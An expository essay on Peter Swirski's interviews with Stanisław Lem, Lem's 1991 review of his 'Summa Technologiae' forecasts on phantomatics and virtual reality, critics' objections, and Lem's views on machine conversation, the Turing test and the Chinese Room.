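# Stanisław Lem's conversations with Peter Swirski on science, philosophy and technology

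## The interviews, the essay and the books they appeared in

Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) was a Polish novelist and essayist who wrote about the long-term future of technology. Most English readers know him for the novel *Solaris* (1961), though he ranked his fiction below his essays. Peter Swirski, a Canadian literary scholar, interviewed him in June 1992 and July 1994 and published both interviews in *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* (Northwestern University Press, 1997; hereafter the Reader). The book also contains Swirski's translation of "Thirty Years Later", a 1991 essay in which Lem checked the forecasts he had made in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). In the three texts, Lem discusses forecasting, simulated reality, artificial intelligence, evolution and the limits of knowledge.

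### Lem, Swirski and the *Summa*

Lem came from Lwów, now Lviv in Ukraine, and was studying medicine there when the Nazi occupation interrupted his studies. He was Jewish and survived on false papers, working as a car mechanic and welder, while most of his family died in the Holocaust, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław*. He did not speak for any scientific institution when he wrote the *Summa*. Leś (2015) notes in *Summa technologiae odnaleziona w przekładzie* that Lem admitted he was not a professional specialist in any of the disciplines the book covers. Lem had stopped writing fiction by the time Swirski met him, and his last novel, *Fiasco*, came out in 1987.

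Swirski was then at the start of his career. Beatie, in *A review of Stanisław Lem*, dates Swirski's work on Lem from a 1992 article in *Science Fiction Studies*. He took his doctorate at McGill University in 1996 and was lecturing there when the Reader appeared. His command of both Polish and English, together with some training in the philosophy of science, set him apart from other North American critics of Lem. Csicsery-Ronay (1998), who had also interviewed Lem, thought Swirski uniquely placed for the job in *The Curmudgeon of Krakow*.

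The *Summa* is a book of essays whose title plays on the *Summa Theologiae* of Thomas Aquinas. Lem opens with the difficulties of forecasting, then compares the evolution of living things with that of machines. Later chapters cover civilisations in space, artificial intelligence (which Lem called intellectronics), simulated experience, and the possibility of growing scientific knowledge automatically instead of discovering it piece by piece. In the last chapter, he criticises the human body as a piece of engineering. The first edition also had a ninth chapter, on art, which Lem cut after the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski attacked it.

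In his comment on the book, copied in FoAM's *Summa Technologiae*, Lem gave its slogan as "to catch up and outrun Nature". Engineers would first learn to do what evolution does and then do it better. He also compared the book to a climbing guide to the Alps, whose author does not claim that every climber must reach every peak. He said he had written about what could happen, not what would. This makes his forecasts harder to score, because a claim that something could happen is much harder to refute than a claim that it will.

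No complete English translation existed for 49 years. Leś reports two explanations that don't fit together well. The American literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles blamed Lem. By her account, he responded to a proposal to translate the book by blustering about whether American translators were capable of it, and he apparently expected the sort of money Hollywood pays for film rights. Lem complained to the Polish interviewer Stanisław Bereś that nobody in the West outside Germany had dared to translate it. Some Western critics read the book in other languages, including Hungarian. The University of Minnesota Press published Joanna Zylinska's complete translation in 2013.

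The *Summa* had no full English translation in 1997, so the Reader mattered more than its size would suggest. Lem quotes the book at length in "Thirty Years Later", which gave English readers access to substantial passages. Csicsery-Ronay called the lack of a translation "scandalous" and hoped that Swirski's excerpts would prompt a publisher to bring out the whole book, which took another fifteen years.

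The first edition of the *Summa* appeared in Kraków in 1964, and Lem gave 1963 as the year of writing. In his preface he also credited a popular book by the Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky, *Universe, Life, Intelligence*, which came out only in 1962. Paisley Livingston, a philosopher who wrote a long critique of "Thirty Years Later", is therefore too early in dating the *Summa* to 1962, along with its forecast of phantomatics, Lem's word for technology that feeds a person artificial sensations indistinguishable from real ones. Leś traces "Thirty Years Later" to the sixth issue for 1991 of *Wiedza i Życie* ("Knowledge and Life"), a Polish popular science magazine, so "thirty years" is a round number for 27, or for 28 counting from the manuscript. Lem had already written a "Twenty Years Later" for the fourth edition of the *Summa* in 1984.

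### What the Reader contains

The title is a little misleading, because a "reader" normally collects samples of an author's work and this one contains no fiction. The book has 129 pages in five parts, and Lemopedia's *Essays and Sketches English Northwestern 1997* lists the page span of each part.

Swirski's introduction, "Stanislaw Lem: A Stranger in a Strange Land" (pages 1–19), treats the novels and the essays as one continuous work based on one theory of history. On this reading, Lem invents crises, often global, to model how a culture would respond, and concludes that a large enough system tends to settle back into equilibrium. Csicsery-Ronay accepted this as a fair account of Lem's thinking but objected that, as a description of the fiction, it would apply equally well to John Christopher or George R. Stewart, two novelists of disaster. It leaves out Lem's irony and his use of language.

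The 1992 interview, "Reflections on Literature, Philosophy, and Science", fills pages 21–66 and is by far the longest part. It came out of "two days of discussions", as Swirski (2015) calls them in *Stanislaw Lem*. Photographs from 1992 in the same book show the two men in the garden behind Lem's house in Kliny, a district of Kraków.

"Thirty Years Later" follows on pages 67–91. Lem wrote it for Polish readers before he had seen Swirski's questions, so it is independent of both interviews. Csicsery-Ronay regarded it as the centrepiece of the book, but found it odd that Lem presented a work that had been on sale in Poland for a generation as if it were a foreign import.

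For the 1994 interview, "Lem in a Nutshell" (pages 93–118), Swirski sent questions and Lem answered in writing. The volume ends with a bibliography (pages 119–129) of Lem's books in Polish and English, his translated articles, and the English-language criticism of his work. It was useful before library catalogues went online, and even reviewers who disliked the rest of the book were grateful for it.

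### Talk and writing as evidence

The two interviews are slightly different kinds of evidence for what Lem believed. In conversation, an interviewer can follow up on a vague answer, and the reader then sees what Lem had to say without time to prepare. But spoken answers are less precise, since an exaggeration that Lem would have cut from a second draft may stay on the page. Swirski also had to fit two days of talk into 46 printed pages, so the choice of what to keep was partly his.

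Lem controlled the wording of his written answers, which Yee (1998), reviewing *A Stanislaw Lem Reader*, described as "almost mini-essays". But nobody could interrupt him as he wrote, and when he found a question dull or awkward he was free to answer a related one instead.

Lem had worked this way before. For an interview that Csicsery-Ronay (1986) published in *Science Fiction Studies*, he received the questions in English and replied in Polish, with 22 answers and two postscripts. Both men preferred the arrangement because it "minimized the loss of information". That reason was largely about language, so it hardly applies to Swirski, who in Csicsery-Ronay's judgement could talk with Lem without appreciable loss. With Swirski, the remaining difference between writing and talking is that Lem could compose his answers instead of improvising them.

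It therefore seems sensible to use the 1994 answers and the 1991 essay for the exact form of Lem's positions, and the 1992 talk for how he defended himself under questioning. A view he put forward in all three can be attributed to him about as confidently as this kind of evidence allows. Where the 1992 and 1994 texts differ, a change of mind is not the most likely explanation, since only two years separate them and Csicsery-Ronay remarks that Lem "almost never changes his mind".

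Swirski himself has blurred the distinction between the 1992 talks and the 1994 written interview at least once. In his 2015 book, he recalls Lem telling him "point blank" during the talks that he would rather answer questions from the borderline of philosophy of science and literature than discuss his own fiction. But Swirski cites page 117, which belongs to the written interview. If the reference is right, Lem was stating a considered preference in writing rather than speaking impatiently in the garden.

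### How reviewers received it

Reviewers of the Reader disagreed mainly about whether so short a book could do justice to its subject. Peter Butko, writing in *Canadian Slavonic Papers* in 2001, thought it could. He called the book "small in volume, but dense in ideas" and indispensable to anyone who reads Lem. He found the introduction condensed and insightful, and the 1992 interview relaxed and conversational. He considered the 1994 interview deeper and more scholarly, as one might expect given that Lem had time to write out his answers.

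Marilyn Jurich had been much harder on the book in *Utopian Studies* in 1999. She granted that it showed sides of Lem that readers without Polish could not otherwise see, but judged it "far more frustrating than it is interesting or significantly informative" because it gave too little insight into either his thought or his art. She and Butko were partly responding to the same fact, that the book is dense and has only 72 pages of interview, which one reader will find concentrated and another thin.

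Jurich and Butko also differed over what the 1992 interview is about. Jurich thought it was mainly about literature, and the 1994 interview mainly about science and philosophy. Butko thought both were about the relation of literature to philosophy and science. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* supports Jurich's view, since it mentions detailed comments by Lem on how quickly political satire dates and on novels about occupied Poland, including a complaint that Jerzy Kosinski's *The Painted Bird* overplays the promiscuity of the peasants. But Yee found little about Lem's own novels anywhere in the volume, and Csicsery-Ronay observed that Swirski cared more for Lem's views on science than for his fiction as such. Jurich probably describes the topics better, while Butko better describes Swirski's approach to them.

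Complete Review gave *A Stanislaw Lem Reader* a B-minus and recommended it reluctantly. Its reviewer thought the interviews were much weaker than Bereś's book-length conversations with Lem, which had no English edition, and questioned the choice of an essay about the *Summa*, which American readers had no chance to read. This last criticism is fair, but until somebody translated the *Summa*, Lem's quotations from it were better than nothing. Publishers Weekly's 1997 review warned that most people would find the *Reader* difficult and preferred *Microworlds*, a collection of Lem's own essays, as an introduction. Kirkus Reviews, however, thought the *Reader* was probably the best quick introduction available.

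The most useful criticism here is a remark in Publishers Weekly that Swirski was content to explain Lem's ideas and did not evaluate them. Swirski admired Lem and shared many of his interests. Csicsery-Ronay noticed that Swirski was keener than Lem on one subject, mathematical literary criticism. Asked whether there was hope for it, Lem replied that making criticism scientific would probably be worse than the existing fuzziness, and that art is not a form of cognition. Still, tests of Lem's claims mostly have to come from outside the interviews.

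### Swirski's later books on Lem

Swirski kept writing about Lem for the next two decades, and several of his books return to topics from the interviews. They are mostly criticism, by Swirski and others, rather than a continuation of the conversation. In a review of *Stanislaw Lem, Philosopher of the Future*, Vidmar (2016) says Lem was convinced that literature is a valuable tool for gaining knowledge. That view is close to Swirski's own theory of fiction and hard to reconcile with Lem's answer about art and cognition. The circle of contributors is also small. Butko and Csicsery-Ronay, who had both praised the Reader, later wrote for a collection that Swirski edited, and Vidmar wrote a chapter with him for another.

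- *Between Literature and Science* (2000) pairs Lem with Edgar Allan Poe. Vidmar (2017), in *Where Literature Meets Science and Philosophy*, says that Swirski asks how far each of them ventured into science proper, and that he makes predictions of his own about creative machines.
- Swirski's edited volume *The Art and Science of Stanislaw Lem* (2006, though the online catalogue gives 2008) collects essays by American and European scholars on evolution, virtual reality, scepticism and film, and prints "Smart Robots", a previously unpublished essay by Lem.
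- *From Literature to Biterature* (2013) starts from Lem's 1973 fiction about literature written by computers. According to Vidmar, Swirski disputes Lem's account of machine authorship and moves on to consciousness and machine evolution.
- *Lemography* (2014), which Swirski edited with Waclaw Osadnik, has seven articles. Godhe's *Book Review* singles out Swirski's study of three early novels then untranslated into English: *Man from Mars*, *The Astronauts* and *The Magellan Nebula*.
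- *Stanislaw Lem: Philosopher of the Future* (2015) adds a biography, drawing on the two men's correspondence, and long readings of four novels. It ends with *Fiasco* and with *The Blink of an Eye*, Lem's book of forecasts from 2000.

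## Lem's review of his own forecasts in "Thirty Years Later"

"Thirty Years Later" is mostly about the sixth chapter of the *Summa*, in which Lem described a machine that could give a person a complete artificial experience. By 1991 anyone with enough money could buy virtual reality equipment, and Lem argued that this proved him right. Judging that claim requires comparing the equipment with the machine he described in 1964, which was much stranger than a headset.

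### How phantomatics works

In the *Summa*, Lem starts with an experiment that falls short of phantomatics. A man sits on a veranda, looking at the garden and smelling a rose, while a device records the impulses in all his sensory nerves. The experimenters then lay him in a bath of lukewarm water in a dark room and play the recording back into the same nerves. He sees the garden and smells the rose again. But the recording is fixed, so the illusion breaks as soon as he tries to get up. He reaches for a railing he sees a metre away, and his hand closes on air. Lem compares this to a newcomer at the theatre who shouts advice to Romeo and is surprised when the actor ignores him.

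In phantomatics, the machine supplies all of a person's sensations and also picks up the signals that the brain sends to the muscles. When a man in a pharaoh's throne room turns his head, the machine registers the impulses to his neck and, within a fraction of a second, shows him the back of the room. Lem called this "art with feedback". Nobody could script it fully, since the customer might do anything. The programme would only provide a setting, such as Egypt under the Eleventh Dynasty, and a store of facts for the machine to draw on. In *Lematrix*, Paziński quotes Lem as saying that a person could experience "everything" there.

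That answer needs qualifying, because the machine controls only what reaches the brain and doesn't directly change the person's thoughts. A bank clerk who orders two hours as Napoleon will see Napoleon's face in the mirror and the Old Guard around him, but he will keep his own character and won't speak French unless he already knew it. Lem called this "peripheral" phantomatics, because it works through the nerves leading to the brain. He called altering the brain itself "cerebromatics", and he thought that a thorough enough alteration would amount to murder, since a new person would replace the old one.

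Lem considers several ways a customer who can still think freely might try to detect the deception, and concludes that he can think it probable, even highly probable, that he is in the real world, but can never be certain. The customer could do a hundred squats. If he sweats and his heart pounds, he is awake, because the machine has no control over the lactic acid in his muscles, though the operators could defeat this test by adding carbon dioxide to the air he breathes. He could also go home and check a desk drawer that only he knows sticks. If it slides open easily, that would suggest an illusion, but his wife might then appear and explain that a carpenter came that morning. Asking a friend doesn't help, because the friend may be part of the illusion, in which case the question gives the machine useful information.

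A customer can't be sure that a phantomatic session has ended. In Lem's example, a customer orders a trip to the Rocky Mountains. When it seems to be over, an attendant takes off the electrodes and shows him out, and in the street he sees houses collapsing and a saucer full of Martians landing. The attendant and the removal of the electrodes were part of the programme. Then the saucer vanishes, and a smiling technician explains that it was a bonus. The customer goes home to bed, and the next day he discovers that an old wartime bomb has destroyed his office. Old bombs do go off, so this could be real, but it could also be part of the programme. Lem expected psychiatrists to start seeing patients who feared that somebody had locked them in a phantomatic world.

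### The headset, the data glove and Lem's claim

The equipment Lem describes in 1991 is much simpler. The user puts on a helmet with a display inside it and a data glove that sends his hand movements to a computer. The system provides feedback, which Lem had insisted on in 1964. But the user sees with his own eyes and hears with his own ears. His senses of smell, taste and balance still respond to the room he is standing in, and he can take the helmet off.

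Livingston (1996), in *From Virtual Reality to Phantomatics and Back*, regards this as quite different from Lem's earlier idea of feeding signals straight into the nerves. That is true of the full phantomatic machine, but in 1964 Lem also considered something closer to a headset. He imagined an "anti-eye", worn like a complicated pair of glasses, that would record what each eye sees and later send it back through the pupil in the dark. He worried about focus, because a film settles in advance which objects are sharp, whereas the wearer of an anti-eye must be free to look from a near object to a far one. He then set the device aside as of little use in a full phantomatic machine. The headset of 1991 therefore resembles a component that Lem had already considered and found inadequate.

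Lem nevertheless treated it as a confirmation. He gave the example of a simulated helicopter flight to Seattle so vivid that the passenger might have to reach for a real airsickness bag, and asked, "Does not this suffice to prove my predictions accurate?" In 1964 he had assumed that a machine could produce stimuli indistinguishable from ordinary ones, and he now wrote that this had already happened, apart from some imperfections.

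Lem admitted large imperfections. To keep up with the movements of the glove, the computer had to simplify the picture so drastically that anyone could see it was artificial. Lem expected something like high-resolution television to solve this. He also conceded that no machine could simulate an ordinary conversation, though in 1964 he had thought that only a genius would be hard to imitate. He granted that "phantomatic abduction", in which a person is inside the illusion without knowing it, was still "nothing more than a possibility". In doing so he gave up most of his claim, since abduction was what made phantomatics different from a very good film.

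Lem had personal reasons for pressing the point. Kołakowski had dismissed the book, and now other people were making money from its subject. Leś reports that Lem was openly disappointed that Howard Rheingold, an American technology writer, had received a large advance for a book about virtual reality. In Leś's view, Lem had hoped to be a prophet but became a commentator struggling to catch up with everyone else.

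Lem's grievance is understandable, but his claim to priority is narrower than he made it sound. Livingston points to much older versions of the idea, among them Plato's cave and Adolfo Bioy Casares's novel *The Invention of Morel*. In the *Summa*, Lem himself mentioned science fiction stories whose heroes put electrodes on their heads and find themselves in the Sahara, and complained that the experience ran in only one direction, like a film. He could fairly claim the name as his own, along with a careful analysis of what follows once the illusion responds to the person inside it. Leś thinks priority hardly matters here, because Lem was trying to understand where technology was heading and had not invented or discovered anything.

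### Lem on futurology

Lem presents phantomatics as a rare success for futurology, the systematic forecasting of technology and society. In the *Summa*, he had written that one reason such forecasts usually fail is that people tend to assume a new technology will take over everything, either when it appears or when they first sense it coming. For example, people had expected atomic energy to replace nearly all conventional power stations within a few years. He wrote that forecasts that exaggerate a novelty and extend it in a straight line generally do not come true.

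Lem was ruder about futurology elsewhere. In Culture.pl's *Sci-Fi Author Marek Oramus on Stanislaw Lem*, Oramus recalls Lem comparing it to firing a machine gun in a china shop, because nobody can know what the bullets will hit. Oramus adds that when a writer's scenario happens to match the facts, people call it a fulfilled prophecy.

In "Thirty Years Later", Lem assesses his own forecasts in only one of the eight chapters of the *Summa*. A fair assessment would have to cover the other seven too. Lem also maintained that the book was only about what could happen. If that excuses the machines that were never built, he can't count the arrival of virtual reality as a successful prediction.

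Others have rated the whole book more generously. *New Scientist*, in *A brilliant trip back to the technological future*, credited Lem with anticipating virtual reality, artificial intelligence, the theory of search engines, bionics and nanotechnology. Polak and Krzanowski (2022), in *Stanisław Lem's Visions of a Technological Future*, judge that he foresaw the future of information technology better than most scientific experts.

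Swirski disagrees, arguing in *The Cassandra Syndrome, or How Not to Be a Prophet* (2022) that Lem cared more about the conceptual limits of science than about predicting the future. He uses cloning to show how forecasting goes wrong. Futurologists and novelists had written about it for decades, but none foresaw that a Latin American business would bring it into professional polo. Swirski concludes that futurology is a poor guide to the future, and he applies this conclusion to Lem.

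Yee found that the Reader focuses on Lem as a philosopher and futurologist throughout, including in the interviews. In this chapter of the *Summa*, Lem's philosophy is stronger than his futurology. He says much more about what a perfect illusion would imply than about how to build one. He apologises that his engineering suggestions are primitive, and says he offers them mainly to show that the problem is difficult but solvable.

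### Livingston's four readings

Livingston has some sympathy for Lem. He agrees that a philosopher cannot settle by analysing concepts what engineers will be able to build, and he finds Lem more sober than the academic enthusiasts for virtual reality. His objection is that Lem never commits himself to a single claim that the equipment of 1991 could confirm. He distinguishes four claims that a reader might find in the essay:

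- The possibility claim: there is no contradiction in the idea of a machine that produces a perfect perceptual illusion, meaning one whose artificial origin the person is unable to recognise.
- The full forecast: such an illusion is compatible with physics, biology and the rest of science, and people will one day build a machine that produces it.
- The partial forecast: a perfect illusion is compatible with science, but the machine that people will one day build will only approximate it, and only for some experiences, such as the sights and sounds of things other than human beings.
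- The priority claim: the partial forecast was original when Lem made it, and virtual reality has now almost confirmed it.

The possibility claim is a question of logic, so no equipment could confirm it. The full forecast needs a working machine, and a headset does not qualify even as a flawed one, because Livingston defines a perfect illusion as one the user cannot recognise, and a headset's user can see that the picture is artificial. The full forecast also has no date, so the fact that the machine does not exist yet cannot refute it, but Lem could not yet say that it had come true either.

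The evidence supports the partial forecast, or at least the part about what people will build. Livingston is willing to accept both the forecast and the priority claim if Lem is allowed to assume that screens will improve. But he notices that this leaves little of phantomatics. Someone who can compare what he sees with what he touches and smells knows where he is, so he never faces the question that made the idea disturbing, whether the session has really ended.

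Livingston also accuses Lem of wavering, because Lem writes in some places that the user can recognise the illusion and in others that he can trust nobody. Lem then compares the machine to a chess computer that will one day beat everyone, which Livingston takes as a return to the full forecast. Livingston does not mention that this comparison was already in the *Summa*, in the same passage as the warning about trusting nobody. Since the essay quotes the book at length, part of the wavering is probably a difference between Lem's views in 1964 and in 1991. This makes the essay less muddled than Livingston suggests, but Lem still needed to say which of his claims the headset had confirmed.

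Lipski (2025) notes in *Metafizyka światów fantomatycznych Stanisława Lema* that people now use virtual environments for meetings and for flight and medical simulation, and that goggles make wearers feel as if they are inside the simulated place. But he says that even the most modern equipment does not imitate the world well enough to deceive its user, and that it is at most an early stage of peripheral phantomatics.

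The partial forecast therefore looks safer than it did in 1991, but the machine needed for the full forecast still doesn't exist. Lem did better with a modest prediction that receives less attention. He wrote in 1964 that phantomatics would be good for training doctors, pilots and engineers, whose mistakes would then hurt nobody. Pilots had trained in mechanical simulators since before the Second World War, so the idea wasn't new, but extending it to medicine was a good guess.

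### The scratched CD player

Livingston's second objection would rule out a perfect illusion altogether. He imagines four people who each walk into a room and see the same CD player. The first sees an unfamiliar black box, the second takes it for an amplifier, the third recognises it as a CD player, and the fourth recognises it as John's, with its familiar long scratch. All four receive the same visual input but interpret it differently because of what they already know. A phantomatic machine could satisfy the first three with any realistic CD player, but it would have to include the scratch for the fourth, who expects to see it.

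Livingston argues that even an exact copy of John's house would not solve this. A visitor who wrongly believes that John's CD player is old and scratched would see an unscratched machine, which is not what he expects. To fool him, Livingston argues, the programme must reproduce his mistaken idea of the house, which requires a complete and accurate record of his relevant beliefs. This amounts to mind-reading, which Livingston considers physically, biologically and psychologically impossible. If he is right, the full and partial forecasts both fail, because both include the claim that a perfect illusion is compatible with science.

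The example of the mistaken visitor does not seem to prove this. If he went to the real house, he would also find an unscratched CD player, and he would decide that he had misremembered or that John had bought a new one. The exact copy would surprise him in the same way, so he would have no reason to suspect a machine. An illusion can contradict what a person believes as long as the real world would contradict it too.

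Livingston argues more broadly that knowledge shapes perception, so a designer who lacks a person's concepts cannot work out how things will look to that person. But the four people he describes receive identical input, and their brains do the recognising. A machine would therefore only have to deliver the right input. Lem had relied on the same idea in 1964. He thought that nerves send signals to the brain in practically the same code in everybody, while each brain stores its memories in its own code. He also agreed with Livingston that the machine could not read thoughts, and his sticking drawer is much the same test as the scratch.

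The objection still raises a practical difficulty, though a very large one. To imitate John's house, the operators have to find out what is in it, down to the scratch. Lem himself wondered how closely they would have to spy on a customer to learn about one warped drawer. They can explain away a single mistake with a story about a carpenter, but if the drawer, the front door and the neighbour's voice are all slightly wrong, the customer will stop believing the stories. A walk on the Moon is much easier to fake, because hardly anyone remembers a real one. Livingston's argument makes Lem's most alarming scenes, in which the customer believes he has gone home, the least plausible.

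### Why no civilisation can live wholly in a simulation

Lem thought there was a limit to how many people could live in the illusion, however good it was. "No civilization can phantomize itself one hundred percent", he wrote in the essay, repeating an argument from the *Summa*. Simulated food can make people feel full but cannot nourish them, so anyone who stays inside for long needs real meals. If everybody went in at once, nobody would be left to provide the meals, and the real world would come to a halt.

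Lem then considers a machine that covers a whole planet, with automatic devices that put nutrients into the inhabitants' blood. The inhabitants could live out their lives in comfort, but they would have no real children, so the civilisation would end with them. Lem calls this a peculiar kind of euthanasia and concludes that it will never happen. He makes a similar point about television, arguing that a society could not survive if it consisted entirely of people making programmes and people watching them.

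Lem's conclusion is stronger than his argument supports. He shows that such a civilisation would be short-lived, which doesn't make it impossible, since people can do things that destroy them. Machines able to feed a whole population could presumably also fertilise eggs and bring up children. Later in the same chapter Lem imagines a baby who lives in a simulated cave from its first weeks and grows up as a savage, so he had thought about raising children inside the machine. With automatic reproduction, a simulated population could last as long as the equipment did. Obtaining materials and carrying out repairs in the physical world would not require a person. Since Lem excludes only a figure of one hundred per cent, a civilisation whose members spend most of their time in simulations is compatible with what he says.

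One advantage of the argument is that it does not depend on whether life in a simulation is a deception. Lem usually assumed that it was, though he opened the chapter by doubting whether "illusion" was the right word. Lipski compares him with the philosopher David Chalmers, who holds that a person living in a simulation from birth would be right about most everyday things. When she says she is drinking water, she is right, because "water" means the simulated stuff she has always called by that name. She is mistaken only about what it is ultimately made of. Someone who entered the simulation recently would be wrong more often, because his words still refer to things outside it. Even if Chalmers is right that simulated water is a real digital object, a body connected to Lem's machine would die of thirst if it got no other water.

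## Artificial intelligence and evolution

A phantomatic machine has to simulate people as well as scenery. In 1964 Lem believed that only a genius would be hard to imitate. He conceded this mistake in "Thirty Years Later", where, Livingston reports, he considered ordinary conversation technologically impossible for the machines of the day. The mistake matters beyond phantomatics because much of what Lem believed about machine minds depends on what a machine would need in order to talk.

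### Miss World and Einstein

The *Summa* compares two companions a customer might order, Miss World and Albert Einstein. Lem thought Miss World would be easier to imitate, because a machine imitating Einstein would need the intelligence of a genius. He added that, luckily, far more customers would want to chat with her. The joke has dated badly, and Lem made the technical mistake of judging how hard someone is to imitate by how clever that person is. A beauty queen and a physicist can both follow a change of subject, notice sarcasm and remember what a friend said ten minutes ago. These abilities are hard to program because people use them without being able to say how.

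His confession makes the *Summa* look more naive than it was. Lem had written there that a machine able to imitate an intelligent partner in conversation would be a different device from one that staged a Martian landing, far more complex and incomparably harder to build. A customer who suspected a simulation could therefore test it by calling on a philosopher he knew and drawing him into a discussion. The characters also needed some independence in what they said and did, unless the customer had asked for puppets.

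Lem thought that one machine could run a crowd without being as complex as all the people in it put together. He pointed out that a single sleeping brain produces every stranger who surprises the dreamer. This is a good reason to think that one brain is enough for a crowd, but that brain is human, so the example gives no reason to expect that anything much simpler would be enough.

### Chess and the Turing test

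When Lem compared phantomatics with chess, he also made a forecast that was easier to check. Computers already beat mediocre players in 1964, and he expected them to beat everybody one day. In 1991 the best players could still win, but the forecast came true in May 1997, months before the Reader appeared, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ in a six-game match.

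However, chess is a poor guide to conversation, because its rules determine every legal move, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes who has won. Deep Blue could examine some 200 million positions a second, but it could not have used that speed to decide whether a remark was funny. Its victory confirmed what Lem had said about chess but neither supported nor weakened his claim about imitating people. It also reversed the order he had expected in 1964, at least for this one skill, since a machine defeated the most gifted player in the world before any machine could keep up small talk.

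Machines took another 28 years to manage small talk. In 2021, the philosopher Zebrowski's *Artificial Instinct* still described the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversing with it, as a benchmark that no machine had met. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, then ran the test on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of writing. In their experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges were students and paid volunteers recruited online.

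OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did best. When the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over the real person as the human 73 per cent of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, scored 56 per cent, about what guessing would give. Without the instruction to play a character, the two models scored only 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, scored 23 per cent.

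This suggests that Lem gave up his earlier view too completely, although it does not refute what he said in 1991 about the machines of that time. The model could imitate ordinary people, and the imitation worked best when it pretended to be someone unremarkable. A judge expects little from a shy stranger who types in slang. The study did not test the other half of the 1964 comparison, which was imitating Einstein.

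A phantomatic machine would also face a much harder test than five minutes of typing to a stranger, because a customer who believes he has gone home may talk to his simulated wife all evening.

### A gramophone the size of a planet

Picha (2021), in *The Gramophone*, shows that Lem read the Turing test in the *Summa* as a test of consciousness. On Picha's account, Lem thought that a machine that could talk about anything, for as long as the judge liked, would in fact have experiences, not merely that conversation was the best evidence available. In the sentence Picha quotes, Lem is more cautious and says only that such a machine "behaves like a man or has consciousness". But he goes on to describe machines with "full consciousness", which supports Picha's reading.

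Lem considered an obvious objection to the test. A gramophone the size of a planet would store a hundred trillion recorded answers, and the sound of a question would set off the right one. If this machine could pass the test while understanding nothing, passing would prove very little.

Lem replied that the machine could not pass. A judge could tell it a joke and see whether it laughed, later ask it to repeat the joke, and then ask for a summary. It would eventually fail, because a good answer depends on everything said so far, and the number of possible conversations grows much faster than any stock of recordings. Picha calls this a "conversational explosion". For example, if a judge chooses from only 10,000 possible remarks at each turn, there are 10,000⁴, or 10¹⁶, ways to make the first four remarks, which is a hundred times the number of recordings in Lem's machine.

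The machine's designer, whose pride is hurt, keeps improving it. He gives it a memory, then the ability to draw conclusions, and eventually the ability to recognise the same content in different words, until it is an ordinary thinking machine. Lem asked when it had become conscious and answered that there was no such moment, because consciousness comes in degrees. Disconnecting a few of the machine's parts would slightly reduce its consciousness, much as disease or surgery can in a living brain.

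The weak point is the step at which the machine begins to grasp meaning. Lem doesn't explain how the designer builds in this ability, and Picha complains that it happens "with the wave of a designer's magic wand". Lem is more convincing when he insists that failure proves nothing. His example is a cook who doesn't know the answer to a question about engines but obviously has a mind.

Language models make the question practical. They calculate each reply instead of looking it up, and they can repeat and summarise a joke, so they pass the tests that the gramophone fails. This doesn't mean Lem would have had to call GPT-4.5 conscious. He had in mind an unlimited conversation, not five minutes of chat, and Picha notes that he gave no weight to success in a test that restricted the questions or the subject.

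His view also has an awkward consequence for phantomatics that he doesn't pursue in that chapter. He considers the argument that a customer who murders his enemy in an illusion hurts nobody, and answers that it might train him to commit a real murder. But if the enemy can converse like a person, then by Lem's own standard a mind is involved, either the character's or the machine's.

### The Chinese Room and Lem's later doubts

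In 1980, the American philosopher John Searle published the best-known objection to this view of conversation. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out answers. The people outside think he speaks Chinese. The man understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either.

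Lem answered him in *Tajemnica chińskiego pokoju* ("The Mystery of the Chinese Room", 1996), a book of essays published between the 1994 interview and the Reader. He argued, much as he had about the gramophone, that the room would fail as soon as somebody asked it to explain a figure of speech or summarise a text, so we can learn nothing from it about machines that would succeed.

He also offered a simpler version of the experiment, in which someone reassembles a page of English text from uniquely shaped pieces laid face down. The person can do this by shape alone, so it makes no difference whether they know English. Lem thought it as pointless to look for understanding in the man in the room as in the person assembling the page.

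Picha finds this original and largely convincing. The jigsaw does show that Searle's man is the wrong place to look for understanding. The claim that the room would fail is harder to defend, because Searle's rule book is not limited to simple rules and could contain any program, including one that passes. A language model is a very long series of arithmetical operations, which the man could in principle carry out with pencil and paper, although a single reply would take him far longer than a lifetime. If models can summarise a text, so can a room that runs one. Lem would then have to say that the room as a whole understands Chinese. Searle denies this, and pointing out the weaknesses of a primitive rule book does not settle the disagreement.

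By 1996 Lem may no longer have believed that reproducing human conversation is enough to show a mind. Picha finds two passages in the book in which he is unconvinced. This is a change from the *Summa*, and Lem rarely changed his mind. It brings him closer to Searle, though he still thought Searle's argument was bad.

According to Lemopedia's *Essays and Sketches English McGill-Queen's UP 2006*, the same book contains "Zmyślne roboty", the Polish original of "Smart Robots", so the essay dates from the years of the interviews. Swirski's English translation appeared a decade later, on pages 13 to 21 of his 2006 collection. His publisher advertised the essay as previously unpublished, which can be true only of the English version.

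### Growing minds and knowledge

In the *Summa*, Lem asked how people could build something more intelligent than themselves when they do not understand their own intelligence. *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) collects the passages in which he answers that they may not need to understand it. They could treat the machine as a "black box" and judge it by its results. Lem's proof that this is possible was the human brain, which works well although its owner cannot see how and no engineer designed it.

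A bat finds insects by echo, but neither the bat nor its genes contain a theory of acoustics. Evolution produced this ability over many generations because ancestors that were slightly better at using echoes left more offspring. Lem described heredity as a language that deals with light, heat and electrochemistry in a practical way, without a theory of any of them. He considered it more productive than science, because it "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies".

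Lem wanted to apply the same method to science itself. Vidmar notes that Lem expected computers to produce more information than people could handle. In the *Summa* he proposed to "farm" information. A machine would collect facts, generalise from them and test the generalisations on new facts. Generalisations that predicted badly would be eliminated, as badly adapted animals are. Those that survived might be reliable even if no one could explain them, so this knowledge would be more like a bat's than a physicist's.

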